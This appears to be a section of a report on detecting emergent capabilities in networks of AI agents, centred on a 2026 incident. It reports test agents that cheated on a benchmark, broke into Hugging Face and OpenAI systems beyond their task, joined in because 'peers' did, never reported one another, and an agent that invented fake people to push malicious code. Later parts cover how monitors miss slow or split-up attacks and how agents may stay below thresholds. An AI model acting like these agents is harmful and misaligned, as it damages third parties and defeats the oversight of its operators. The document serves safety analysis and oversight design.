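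None of these alarms came from a system that looked for new capabilities or for coordination between agents. OpenAI (2026) said it deliberately left off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Anderson writes that OpenAI had intentionally disabled monitoring. Based on the technical report, the lack of monitoring looks partly like a gap in coverage, since OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning, but mainly for internal coding agents and not for research tests.

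OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the incident, and the estimate doesn't cover whether staff would have acted on the alert. When staff received an alert on 27 June, the test continued.

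### The attack and its discovery

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, agents obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon they began running their own commands on the company's machines. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

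Accounts of the attack give different starting dates. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for only about two and a half days of that period, which fits OpenAI's dates of 11–13 July for the break-in.

The agents themselves could have reported one another's conduct to a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. The agents did have rules for stopping one another, such as posting "HOLD" or "VETO" on the board. One agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent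 vetoed it as social engineering. In a different case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead.

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but could not identify it. The largest drop in the number of attacking agents may therefore have been an accident. The remaining agents continued until 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

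Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. Its security system used a language model to sort through warning signs, and a combination of these signs revealed the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and informed law enforcement. The company still did not know which model had powered the agents. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. The investigators used an open model on the company's own computers instead.

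On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and they gained further access while staff investigated. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. They still did not know of any link to Hugging Face.

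The two companies connected OpenAI's agents to the breach on 20 July by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory store. That day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack to an unidentified "AI agent framework". OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasises that OpenAI did not know its own agents were behind the breach until a week after it happened.

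Shutting everything down took longer still. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July they found one more version running and shut it down.

The table compares who held the evidence at each stage, who understood it, and who could act.

| Dates in 2026 | Who had evidence | Who understood it | Who could stop the agents | What followed |
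|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May to late May | OpenAI, in its records; one team saw some of the activity | Unclear; the leaders of the July response did not | OpenAI | The board lasted until 6 July |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders | They identified the board but not the danger | OpenAI | The test continued |
| 4–7 July | OpenAI's responders | They saw a security breach but missed the importance of the board | OpenAI | Store offline within a day of the outage; tests resumed on 7 July |
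| 8–13 July | OpenAI, in its records; Hugging Face, in its server logs | Hugging Face, by 13 July | OpenAI; Hugging Face could only lock them out | Lockout about two and a half days after the first data leak |
| 16–19 July | Both companies | Neither knew the whole story | OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping runs five and a half hours after its alert |
| 20–21 July | Both companies | Both, after comparing evidence | OpenAI | Public disclosure on 21 July; last known model version stopped on 29 July |

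OpenAI decided to stop ExploitGym 22 days after the alert of 27 June. Most of the delay came before anyone at the company understood how serious the evidence was. OpenAI could act quickly on a problem it recognised. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts a separate case in which the company paused a pre-release model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

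OpenAI has since changed its rules to shorten this delay. Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under this rule, uncertainty would have been a reason to stop on 27 June. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

### How much the group added

The figures of 1,200 agents, 700 attackers and over 70,000 messages come from METR. The last figure also includes files. The researchers identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and estimated that they had missed a few thousand more. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records date from 7 July or later. The figures therefore leave out the first message board and the later attack on OpenAI's systems. They are also approximate, because the researchers had six days at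 OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts.

Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found the board. Those that did divided up the work and used one another's discoveries. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the others. For example, an agent could arrange for information about the test's scoring program to reach the board after its run had ended. A lone agent could not have used the result, because it would no longer have been running.

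METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. These milestones mostly concerned ways of cheating on the test, though the group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for. METR cautions that it ran no experiments to check how hard the milestones were, and can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

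The evidence of an emergent capability is weaker for the break-in itself. METR traces the credentials and the first data leak to one agent, and the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to another. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the attack to a single instance of its research model. Establishing an emergent capability would require a comparison with one agent that had the group's whole budget, and nobody has published one. METR could not make this comparison because OpenAI had locked the research model away. OpenAI nevertheless states that pooling work took the agents "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Sharing findings let hundreds of agents join quickly, but the public evidence does not show whether a single agent would have failed.

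The effect on behaviour is clearer. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files, and the share then rose rapidly to over 90%. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned that it should continue because "peers" were doing it. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually easy to persuade. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

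A researcher who looked only at the test scores would have had no reason to suspect a group effort. Within hours of starting the new board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they believed the scorer also checked how they had obtained the answers, and they wanted to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

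### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

A smaller incident followed at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise, with internet access allowed and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

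One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise. It also left accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to argue for accepting it. A human maintainer rejected the code.

Again, general security monitoring raised the first alarm, when it detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July. AISI had no system for watching the agents' conduct as the tests ran. Within minutes of the alert, the team was looking at what the agent was doing, and within an hour it had ended all the runs. This was much faster than OpenAI's response, but the behaviour had begun three days before the alert. AISI could stop its own agents, but it needed GitHub's help to remove what they had left behind.

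### What changes in an open marketplace

METR could trace almost any message on the board to the agent that wrote it because it had both the messages and the agents' transcripts. The names on the board were not enough, since any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent impersonated another by mistake, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. If the 1,200 agents on the board had belonged to several hundred companies, each company would have had its own agents' records, the operator of the file store would have had the messages, and Hugging Face would have had its server logs.

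In July, two companies had to compare their findings to discover that they were investigating the same attack, and they did so only after an alert had led OpenAI to search its own files. A victim in an open marketplace might have to approach hundreds of owners, some in other countries and some with good reason not to answer. Understanding the records would also be expensive. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI to study activity mostly from a single week.

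Messages between agents would also stop being a useful warning sign in an open marketplace. OpenAI had not intended its test agents to communicate, so almost any message between them was suspicious. It now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to alert senior staff. Marketplace agents with different owners exchange requests all day, so an observer would have to tell harmful collaboration from ordinary trade.

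No single party could stop such a group outright. Each deployer could switch off its own agents. A developer that hosts a model could cut off every agent running on it, including those of uninvolved customers, but agents on other models would continue. The operator of the file store could delete the message board. OpenAI deleted it by accident on 6 July, and agents had a new board within three days. Agents also passed some files through outside services, so closing one channel would not have separated them completely.

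Companies in a marketplace would also have less incentive to stop. When OpenAI pauses a test because of an uncertain alert, it delays its own work. In a marketplace, the company that notices a problem may have to persuade other companies to interrupt paid work, and they may see nothing wrong in their own agents' records.

The tests were in some ways more dangerous than an ordinary marketplace, because the agents had very large budgets, tasks that were sometimes impossible, and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But deployers in an open marketplace choose their own instructions, and some run open models without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI expects many other models, including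 open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

Hugging Face's response would carry over best to a marketplace, because a company can lock agents out of its own systems without knowing who owns the agents or asking anyone's permission. But the lockout protected only Hugging Face. The agents still running at OpenAI turned to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

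## How could anyone detect a new capability in a network of agents?

Nobody can test every combination of agents in advance. A marketplace of 1,000 agents has 499,500 possible pairs and 166,167,000 groups of three. Testing every group of three would take 316 years at one minute per test. There are about 41 billion groups of four, the size of the team in the financial report example. These counts leave out the agents' tools and the order in which the agents work, and either can change what a group can do. Results would also go out of date whenever an owner rewrote an agent's instructions or a developer updated a model.

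Most possible groups of agents will never form, so testers could focus on the ones customers use most. That would cover much of the traffic, but a new capability may well come from a group that nobody has tried. So somebody would have to watch the network while it runs and know what to look for.

### Five signals

Tomašev and colleagues think a network could become highly capable without any clear moment when it happens, so they propose following trends as well as watching for single events. One trend is the difficulty of the hardest tasks that groups complete, which an observer could track by grading tasks by difficulty and checking each month which ones groups finish successfully. A rise points to a new group capability only if the best member could not do the same work alone with the group's resources. Anthropic's 45 bug-hunting agents could easily mislead an observer on this point, because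 much of their apparent advantage came from being free to search more code. Success is also hard to confirm. Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* that no established framework measures the quality of results across a chain of agents.

An observer could also track how often new partnerships bring new abilities. The observer would record which agents have worked together and, whenever a group forms for the first time, check whether it completes a kind of task that none of its members had completed before. If one new partnership in 1,000 did so last month and one in 100 does so this month, the network has become better at combining its members, perhaps because somebody has released a better orchestrator. But the record is only reliable if the observer can reliably identify each agent. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may disappear and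 restart, copy themselves or act through proxies, so an old partnership can look like a new one.

Sudden jumps in success are simpler to measure, as long as the tasks stay comparable, but their causes are harder to establish. A model update can improve thousands of agents overnight without changing how they cooperate. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to create something impressive, more than half built either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws images by simulating light. A sudden rise in one kind of work may therefore have nothing to do with teamwork. Agents can also work as a group without it showing in their test scores, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

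Hoarding resources is a warning sign because an ambitious group of agents needs computing power, money and accounts. An observer can add up what each set of linked agents uses and look for any set whose share grows unusually fast. Tomašev and colleagues would also count new agents created by existing ones and new tools in the network. Ordinary growth can also set off such an alarm. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which signs of AI authorship in MCP servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, so an alarm set at the early 2025 level would have kept going off.

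The remaining signal is a stable, densely connected cluster of agents, which Tomašev and colleagues call an "intelligence core". The table lists the data required to detect each signal and who would normally hold that data.

| Signal | Data needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks completed | Task descriptions, checked results, and each member's results alone | Orchestrators' deployers have the tasks and results; builders have tests of single agents |
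| New abilities from new partnerships | A history of who worked with whom, and with what result | The marketplace operator, if the work runs through its systems; otherwise each deployer has a part |
| Jumps in success | Repeated results on comparable tasks | Deployers, or anyone who regularly sends agents the same test tasks |
| Hoarding of resources | Computing use, spending, new accounts and new agents | Cloud providers, model developers, payment networks and registries |
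| Dense clusters | Records of calls between agents | Each deployer for its own agents; the marketplace operator for calls through its systems |

### Finding a cluster

An interaction graph is a map of which agents call which others, how often and for what. To find clusters in it, an observer can draw a link between any two agents that exchanged a task during the week, and then ask how many of an agent's partners also deal with one another. The usual measure is the clustering coefficient:

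*C = 2e / k(k − 1)*

Here *k* is the number of partners an agent has, and *e* is the number of links among those partners. The coefficient runs from 0, when no partners deal with one another, to 1, when they all do.

Suppose agent A from the financial report hires a translator, E, as well as B, C and D. These four partners could form six links among themselves. In the first week everything goes through A, so the coefficient is 0. By the eighth week, B sends filings straight to C, C sends its figures to D, and D asks B for missing news. Three of the six links now exist, so the coefficient is 2 × 3 / (4 × 3) = 0.5. If this pattern lasts, B, C and D have become a stable group that may no longer need A to manage it.

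The measure misses some groups. The team could already produce the report in the first week, when its coefficient was 0, and an orchestrator whose helpers never communicate with one another will always score 0, however capable the team is. The measure would also have missed OpenAI's agents, because a map of direct calls would have shown them all using the same package store but no links between them. An observer could add shared stores to the map, but a popular store would then connect almost every agent.

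A dense cluster may also be an ordinary supply chain. The agents of a shop, its wholesaler, a haulier and a bank might exchange tasks every day for years, and on the graph they would look just like an intelligence core. The graph is therefore more useful for choosing which groups to examine than for deciding which are dangerous. The next step would be to check whether the group is doing kinds of work new to its members and whether it is gathering resources. Tomašev and colleagues look for groups that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across a broad range of subjects. This test would rule out the supply chain, but also a group that was dangerous in only one field, such as hacking.

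### Noticing a change

Once an observer has picked a group and a quantity to follow, a statistical rule can decide when a change is large enough to matter. Suppose B, C and D normally finish about ten hard tasks a week between them. One such rule, the cumulative sum, ignores small rises of up to two tasks and adds up anything beyond that:

*S(this week) = the larger of 0 and S(last week) + tasks finished − 12*

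The rule raises an alarm when S exceeds 10. The middle row of the table shows how it would work over eight weeks.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks finished | 9 | 11 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| S, with normal fixed at ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | **12** |
| S, with normal taken from the previous three weeks | – | – | – | 1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

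The alarm comes in week 8. A rule that looked at each week separately and waited for, say, 20 tasks would not have triggered, because no single week was remarkable. But the fixed rule would keep raising alarms if the group had improved for an innocent reason, such as a model update. Recalculating what is normal from recent weeks could stop these alarms, but it can also miss a gradual rise. In the bottom row, where normal is the average of the previous three weeks, the same rise never comes near the threshold.

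Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found the same dilemma in simulations. A control chart is a simpler rule that raises an alarm when a measurement falls outside its usual range. In the simulations, five agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, and the answers to ten of these changed over time. A chart with a fixed range raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned the new answers, while one that recalculated the range from the last 200 rounds mostly avoided them. The second chart clearly caught a planted agent that suddenly began giving false answers. When the planted agent changed gradually, the chart rarely raised an alarm, even though the honest agents' accuracy fell and did not recover.

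In a larger simulation with simple stand-ins for language models, 100 planted agents in a network of 100,000 spread a false answer to 57% of the others. The chart raised no more alarms than in a clean network. Helm and colleagues also prove that a chart with a moving range can miss a change that is slow enough, under assumptions that real networks would only roughly meet. Cumulative sums can also miss slow changes if their baseline moves. The researchers suspect that no monitor can both allow all honest learning and catch every slow change, though running several kinds of chart together may make evasion harder.

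These charts track the agents' answers to a fixed set of questions, using the method in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025). The method puts the same questions to an agent on two dates, converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and measures the distance between the two sets. It then shuffles the answers between the dates many times, remeasuring the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the agent has probably changed.

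Bridgeford and Helm tried this on 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress, each drawing on one member's tweets, at 14 dates from 2018 to 2024. Answers about public health shifted most around the first two years of COVID-19, with a correlation of 0.51 that chance would produce about 1.4% of the time. The link was weaker for general politics (0.34) and absent for sweets and chocolate (0.01). The result is well controlled, but the agents did not work together, and the study measured changes of opinion rather than new capabilities. In simulations, the test for single agents wrongly reported a change in 5–10% of unchanged agents, which would mean 50 to 100 false alarms each time somebody ran it on a marketplace of 1,000 unchanged agents. A test of whole groups needed fewer resources and kept close to its intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

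This method is attractive for an open marketplace because it doesn't require anyone's records. Anyone who can send tasks to agents can ask them questions, and questions to an orchestrator would test the whole group behind it. It would be expensive, since one round on one topic took 247,500 answers from the 99 agents and some owners would charge for answers. Other owners would refuse to let their agents be questioned. A more basic difficulty is that the questions have to touch on whatever has changed. Bridgeford and Helm say there is little principled guidance on choosing questions, and somebody looking for an unknown capability has even less to go on. Helm and colleagues add that detection may be much harder for an observer who can watch the agents but not question them.

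Agents may also adapt to the monitor. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any threshold they know about. They recommend changing the thresholds and keeping them secret, as financial auditors do with their checks. This could work in a marketplace with one operator, but in an open marketplace many parties would have to keep the secret, and owners whose agents lost work to false alarms would reasonably demand to know the rule. Secrecy also doesn't help detect gradual change if the monitor keeps updating its normal range to match recent activity, because a slow enough rise stays within that range. Anderson warns that developers can make bad behaviour harder to detect during training. If an AI grader penalises bad behaviour that still earns high rewards, the models come under pressure to do it more subtly.

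### Ten dangerous chains in a million

Even an excellent monitor can raise mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a marketplace handles a million chains of tasks a day and ten of them are dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of the dangerous chains and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. If each alarm takes half an hour to review, 63 people would need a full working day to review them all, and about 99% of the chains they reviewed would be harmless. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless chain in 100,000.

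A second monitor could check the alarms from the first. If it were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, the pair would raise about one false alarm a day and still catch nearly all the dangerous chains. But both monitors are likely to wrongly flag some of the same odd but harmless chains, so the actual gain would be smaller. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the number of false alarms as the practical limit, because a deployer can stop or escalate only a small share of harmless traffic. It therefore judges monitors by how much they catch at a chosen rate of false alarms.

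Monitors in current research are a long way from 99% and 0.1%. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, with one that looks across many user accounts. In the test attacks, an orchestrator split hacking exercises into innocent-looking pieces and gave them to separate agents. The cross-account monitor scores each conversation for suspicion, then groups conversations with similar content, whichever account they come from. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the latest request.

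With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81–87% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% with a similar rate of false alarms. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught only 65.8% and the standard one 55%, each with false alarms in about 1.5% of harmless conversations. Looking across accounts helps, but at that false-alarm rate, a marketplace with a million chains a day would have nearly 15,000 false alarms, and its dangerous chains would be 1,000 times rarer than the attacks in this test. All the traffic was simulated, and Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could still get some of the work past the monitor.

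Extra records alone are not enough. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a study in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that just saw more of the history missed it, and only one that kept a running list of suspicious signs caught it. Anderson cites similar evidence from Makins and colleagues that monitoring agents one by one fails when someone has split a harmful task among them, and knows of no current protocol that monitors agents any other way.

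In 2025, a hacking group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude agents in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. Each agent did a small task that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic's monitoring didn't flag the tasks as parts of an attack. Brown and colleagues recount that the company later identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. It could do so because every session ran on Claude. If the hackers had hired agents from several developers, each developer would have held only some of the evidence.

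### Seeing only part of the chain

The million-chain calculation assumed that the monitor sees everything. Suppose instead that a chain has five links and the monitor has a 60% chance of seeing each one. Its chance of seeing the whole chain is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. On average, it would see fewer than one of the ten dangerous chains a day in full, so however accurate it was, it would miss most of them if it needed the whole chain to recognise the danger. It would see at least four of the five links about a third of the time. To see complete chains half the time, it would need to see 87% of all links.

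The 8% figure assumes that the gaps fall at random, which they often won't. A marketplace operator might see every link in the 60% of chains that run through its own systems and nothing of the rest, which is far better than seeing 8% of chains whole. But agents with something to hide could work elsewhere.

Reid and colleagues argue that gaps are unavoidable in open settings, because nobody has the authority to make everyone keep shared records. Agents can also create new places to meet. In the AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, agents set up a GitHub page where outside agents could contact them and added themselves to public registries. No marketplace operator would automatically have a record of those contacts.

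Pooling records can close many of the gaps. If two observers each see a random 60% of links and pool their records, together they see 84% of links and about 42% of complete chains. Three observers see 72% of complete chains. The records must use the same label for each task, so that observers can match A's record of a request to B with B's record of it. Observers must also report honestly. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents' reputations depend on reports from other agents, those agents can inflate or poison the scores, and shared records of success would be open to similar tampering.

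To do this, the owners would have to reveal private information and trade secrets, such as the client's interests and D's methods in the financial report example. They could remove the contents and share only who called whom, but that would still identify customers and suppliers, and it would leave out the text that Brown and colleagues' monitor uses to connect related tasks. Pooling prices could also help agents collude, since Anthropic's selling agents needed only a public list of prices to do so.

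Tomašev and colleagues propose a tamper-proof log of transactions and decisions, along with shared incident-reporting centres open only to vetted overseers and approved monitoring systems. They acknowledge that such central infrastructure creates its own danger, because whoever took control of it could disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon. It would also attract ordinary thieves.

A more modest arrangement would let owners keep their records and answer specific questions about them. OpenAI and Hugging Face did something like this in July, when they connected their two investigations by comparing credentials. This approach shares far less confidential information. But someone must already suspect something to know what to ask, so this arrangement suits investigation better than detection.

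### Simulated markets and group tests

Researchers can avoid the secrecy problem by building their own marketplace. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's open-source simulation, in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The agents can search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. These actions all pass through one central server, so the researchers can see every step in every chain of interactions.

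In the simulation, agents came close to the best possible results for customers only when search worked ideally, and results got sharply worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. Bansal and colleagues studied how well such markets work and how easily agents can be manipulated, but did not test ways of detecting new capabilities.

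A researcher could adapt the simulation to test how well a monitor detects new capabilities. The researcher could plant a group with a known joint capability among thousands of ordinary agents, hide 40% of the links from the monitor, and count how often it found the group and how many supply chains it flagged by mistake. Because the central server keeps the full record, the researcher would know the right answer every time.

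No published study has validated any of these methods on a live open marketplace. Bridgeford and Helm used imitation politicians, Helm and colleagues used simulated networks, and Brown and colleagues mixed their own attacks into recorded harmless traffic. A live trial would be much harder to score, because nobody would know which groups had actually gained a new capability. If a monitor raised no alarms, researchers couldn't tell whether it had missed something or there was nothing to detect.

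Developers could provide some of the missing information by testing groups of agents before they release a model, which would show observers what groups of that model can already do. But Anderson found that developers rarely publish such tests. Testing a group that includes other developers' agents would also require access to those competitors' agents and, for a fair comparison, each agent's results when working alone.

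## What can agent protocols record, refuse or revoke?

In an open marketplace, the obvious source of the records a monitor needs is the messages that agents send over A2A and MCP. The recipient of each message also has a chance to refuse it. How far anyone can rely on these records and refusals depends on the wording of the two standards, which use "must" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for an option. The latest versions are A2A 1.0, which its maintainers finalised in March 2026 and updated slightly in May, and the MCP revision of 28 July 2026.

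### One task, message by message

In the financial report example, agent A asks agent B for news and filings about a manufacturer, and B gets some of them from a paid archive. Suppose A and B communicate over A2A, and the archive runs an MCP server.

Agent A first needs B's agent card. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a two-part guide for builders, explains that B publishes the card at a fixed path on its website, where any program can fetch it. The card lists B's skills, the addresses where B accepts tasks, and the kinds of credentials it requires. The skills are free text with tags and examples, so a model usually has to read them to decide whether B suits the job. An observer trying to predict which agents could combine dangerously would have to work from the same loose descriptions.

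A then obtains credentials, such as an access token, outside A2A. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, B must check every request against its declared authentication requirements. If B declares none, it can serve anyone. Agents in production must encrypt their traffic, which keeps outsiders on the network from reading it.

When A sends its request, B may answer at once or create a task, a unit of work with an identifier that only B can choose. If B hires another agent for part of the job, that agent creates a new identifier, so an investigator with records from both exchanges can't match them by task identifier alone.

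A task is first marked as submitted, then as working. B can pause it to wait for more information, or for a credential or somebody's approval. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A can ask B for the current state, keep a connection open for updates, or give B a web address to send them to. B decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and A must not rely on that history unless they have agreed on it separately.

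B searches the archive by sending an MCP request that names a tool and gives its inputs. The July revision removed sessions, so each request now carries the protocol version and B's technical capabilities. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, B should also identify itself, and requests over the web must name the method and the tool in a header. A gateway (a relay that applies an owner's rules to traffic) can therefore count or block calls to a particular tool without reading the rest of the message.

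The archive replies to B, which sends A the finished files. A2A doesn't cover what B did to get them. One example in the specification attaches a list of sources to a result, but A would still have to trust that B's list is accurate.

| Step | Record | Who can keep it | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The card; perhaps a log of who fetched it | A, B and any registry that A searched | Anyone can read a public card, but not the log |
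| Authentication | A's account and credentials | A, B and whoever issued the credentials | Usually nobody |
| Request | The message and any task identifier | A and B | A gateway or hosting company that either side uses |
| Task states | Changes of state, and the messages B chose to keep | A and B | Anyone whom B authorises to follow the task |
| Tool call | Tool name, inputs and answer | B and the archive | A gateway on either side; A sees nothing |
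| Result | The files and B's description of them | A and B | Whoever A passes them to |

### Identity

The table below lists the main controls and their status. "Required" means that an agent has to support the control to comply with the standard, though an agent can still break the rules.

| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Signed agent cards | Optional in A2A |
| Identity tied to a legal owner | Proposed |
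| Tokens that work at only one service | Required of MCP servers that use its authorisation rules, which are themselves optional |
| Permissions that narrow along a chain | Optional; the parties must arrange it |
| Trace identifiers | Optional in both |
| Tamper-evident logs | Proposed |
| Registry admission and removal | Optional; each registry makes its own rules |
| Revocation of credentials | Optional; depends on the issuer |
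| Rate limits | Optional |
| Task cancellation | A2A agents must support requests, but need not succeed |
| Spending mandates | Optional, in a separate payment protocol |

To sign a card, its owner puts the text into a standard form and computes a signature from it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the card. This helps against shadowing, in which a criminal copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that tasks go to the criminal. But the criminal can sign the altered card with a new key, so A has to know which key to expect.

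The Agentic AI Foundation presents signed cards as a way to verify identity, but Ghumare notes that a signature protects the card's contents and leaves A to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the provider field is optional, so the card may not name an organisation. A signature also does not stop an owner from hiding instructions in the card's text to manipulate any model that reads it.

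In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced plans to launch the Agent Name Service, which would go further. It would link each agent to an internet domain name and support Legal Entity Identifiers, which are standard codes for registered organisations. A victim of an attack could then find out which company to call. But support for the codes doesn't oblige anyone to have one, and a registered company can be a shell with no staff.

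### Permissions

MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. An authorisation server, which may belong to a separate company, asks the user for consent where necessary and issues a token with specific permissions, such as reading files but not deleting them. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) rules, the archive must check that the token was issued for the archive's own use, so a dishonest tool that receives B's token can't use it at another service that follows the rules. But a server can comply with MCP without using these rules, as WorkOS (2026) confirms for the July revision.

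Ideally, permissions would also shrink as a job moves along the chain. The adviser's client might let A see a list of investments and spend £20 on research. A would then let B spend £5 at one archive but not see the list, and B could pass on no more than it had received. An OAuth extension lets an agent exchange its token for a narrower one, but A2A leaves authorisation to each agent's builder. B will often have its own account with the archive, and then the limits the client set for A don't apply to B's searches.

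A2A gives agents a standard way to stop and ask. If the archive wants a higher fee, B can pause the task and explain what it needs, and A can approve, refuse or negotiate. A can also pause its own task and pass the question to whoever hired it, and so on until it reaches a person. Ghumare recommends sending any credential directly to the agent that asked for it, because every agent that relays a credential can read it. An approval doesn't automatically cover later requests in the same task. Pausing for approval is a useful form of human control, but it happens only if B recognises that the step needs approval or a rule set by B's owner requires it.

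### Traces and logs

A trace identifier is a random number that A creates for the whole job and attaches to its requests. B copies the number onto its own calls, and every party logs it. Anyone who later collects the logs then has the common label needed to put the chain back together.

The July revision of MCP documents standard fields for trace identifiers, taken from OpenTelemetry, a widely used system for monitoring software. A2A has an official example extension for tracing, and its Python software kit offers OpenTelemetry as an optional extra. Ghumare reports that, in practice, each layer still does its own monitoring. One careless or dishonest agent can break a trace by leaving out the identifier. In a chain of five links, four agents have to copy it. If each agent copies it 90% of the time, only about two thirds of chains (0.9⁴) will have a complete trace.

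Logs raise a further problem, because their owners can edit them. A tamper-evident log links its entries with hashes, short codes computed from an entry's contents:

*hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)*

Here *H* is a function whose output changes unpredictably if any of its input changes. If B rewrites the third entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. This exposes the edit only if someone else has kept a copy of a later hash, since otherwise B could recalculate them all. The hashes also don't show whether B's entries were true or whether B left some out.

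*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) found no tamper-evident log in either standard. MCP is also phasing out its feature for sending log messages from a tool to an agent, in favor of outside software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes an auditable record that runs from the original data to the final action, with one entry for each handoff between agents. This record would work well for an investigation if every owner in the chain agreed to contribute to it.

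### Refusing and stopping

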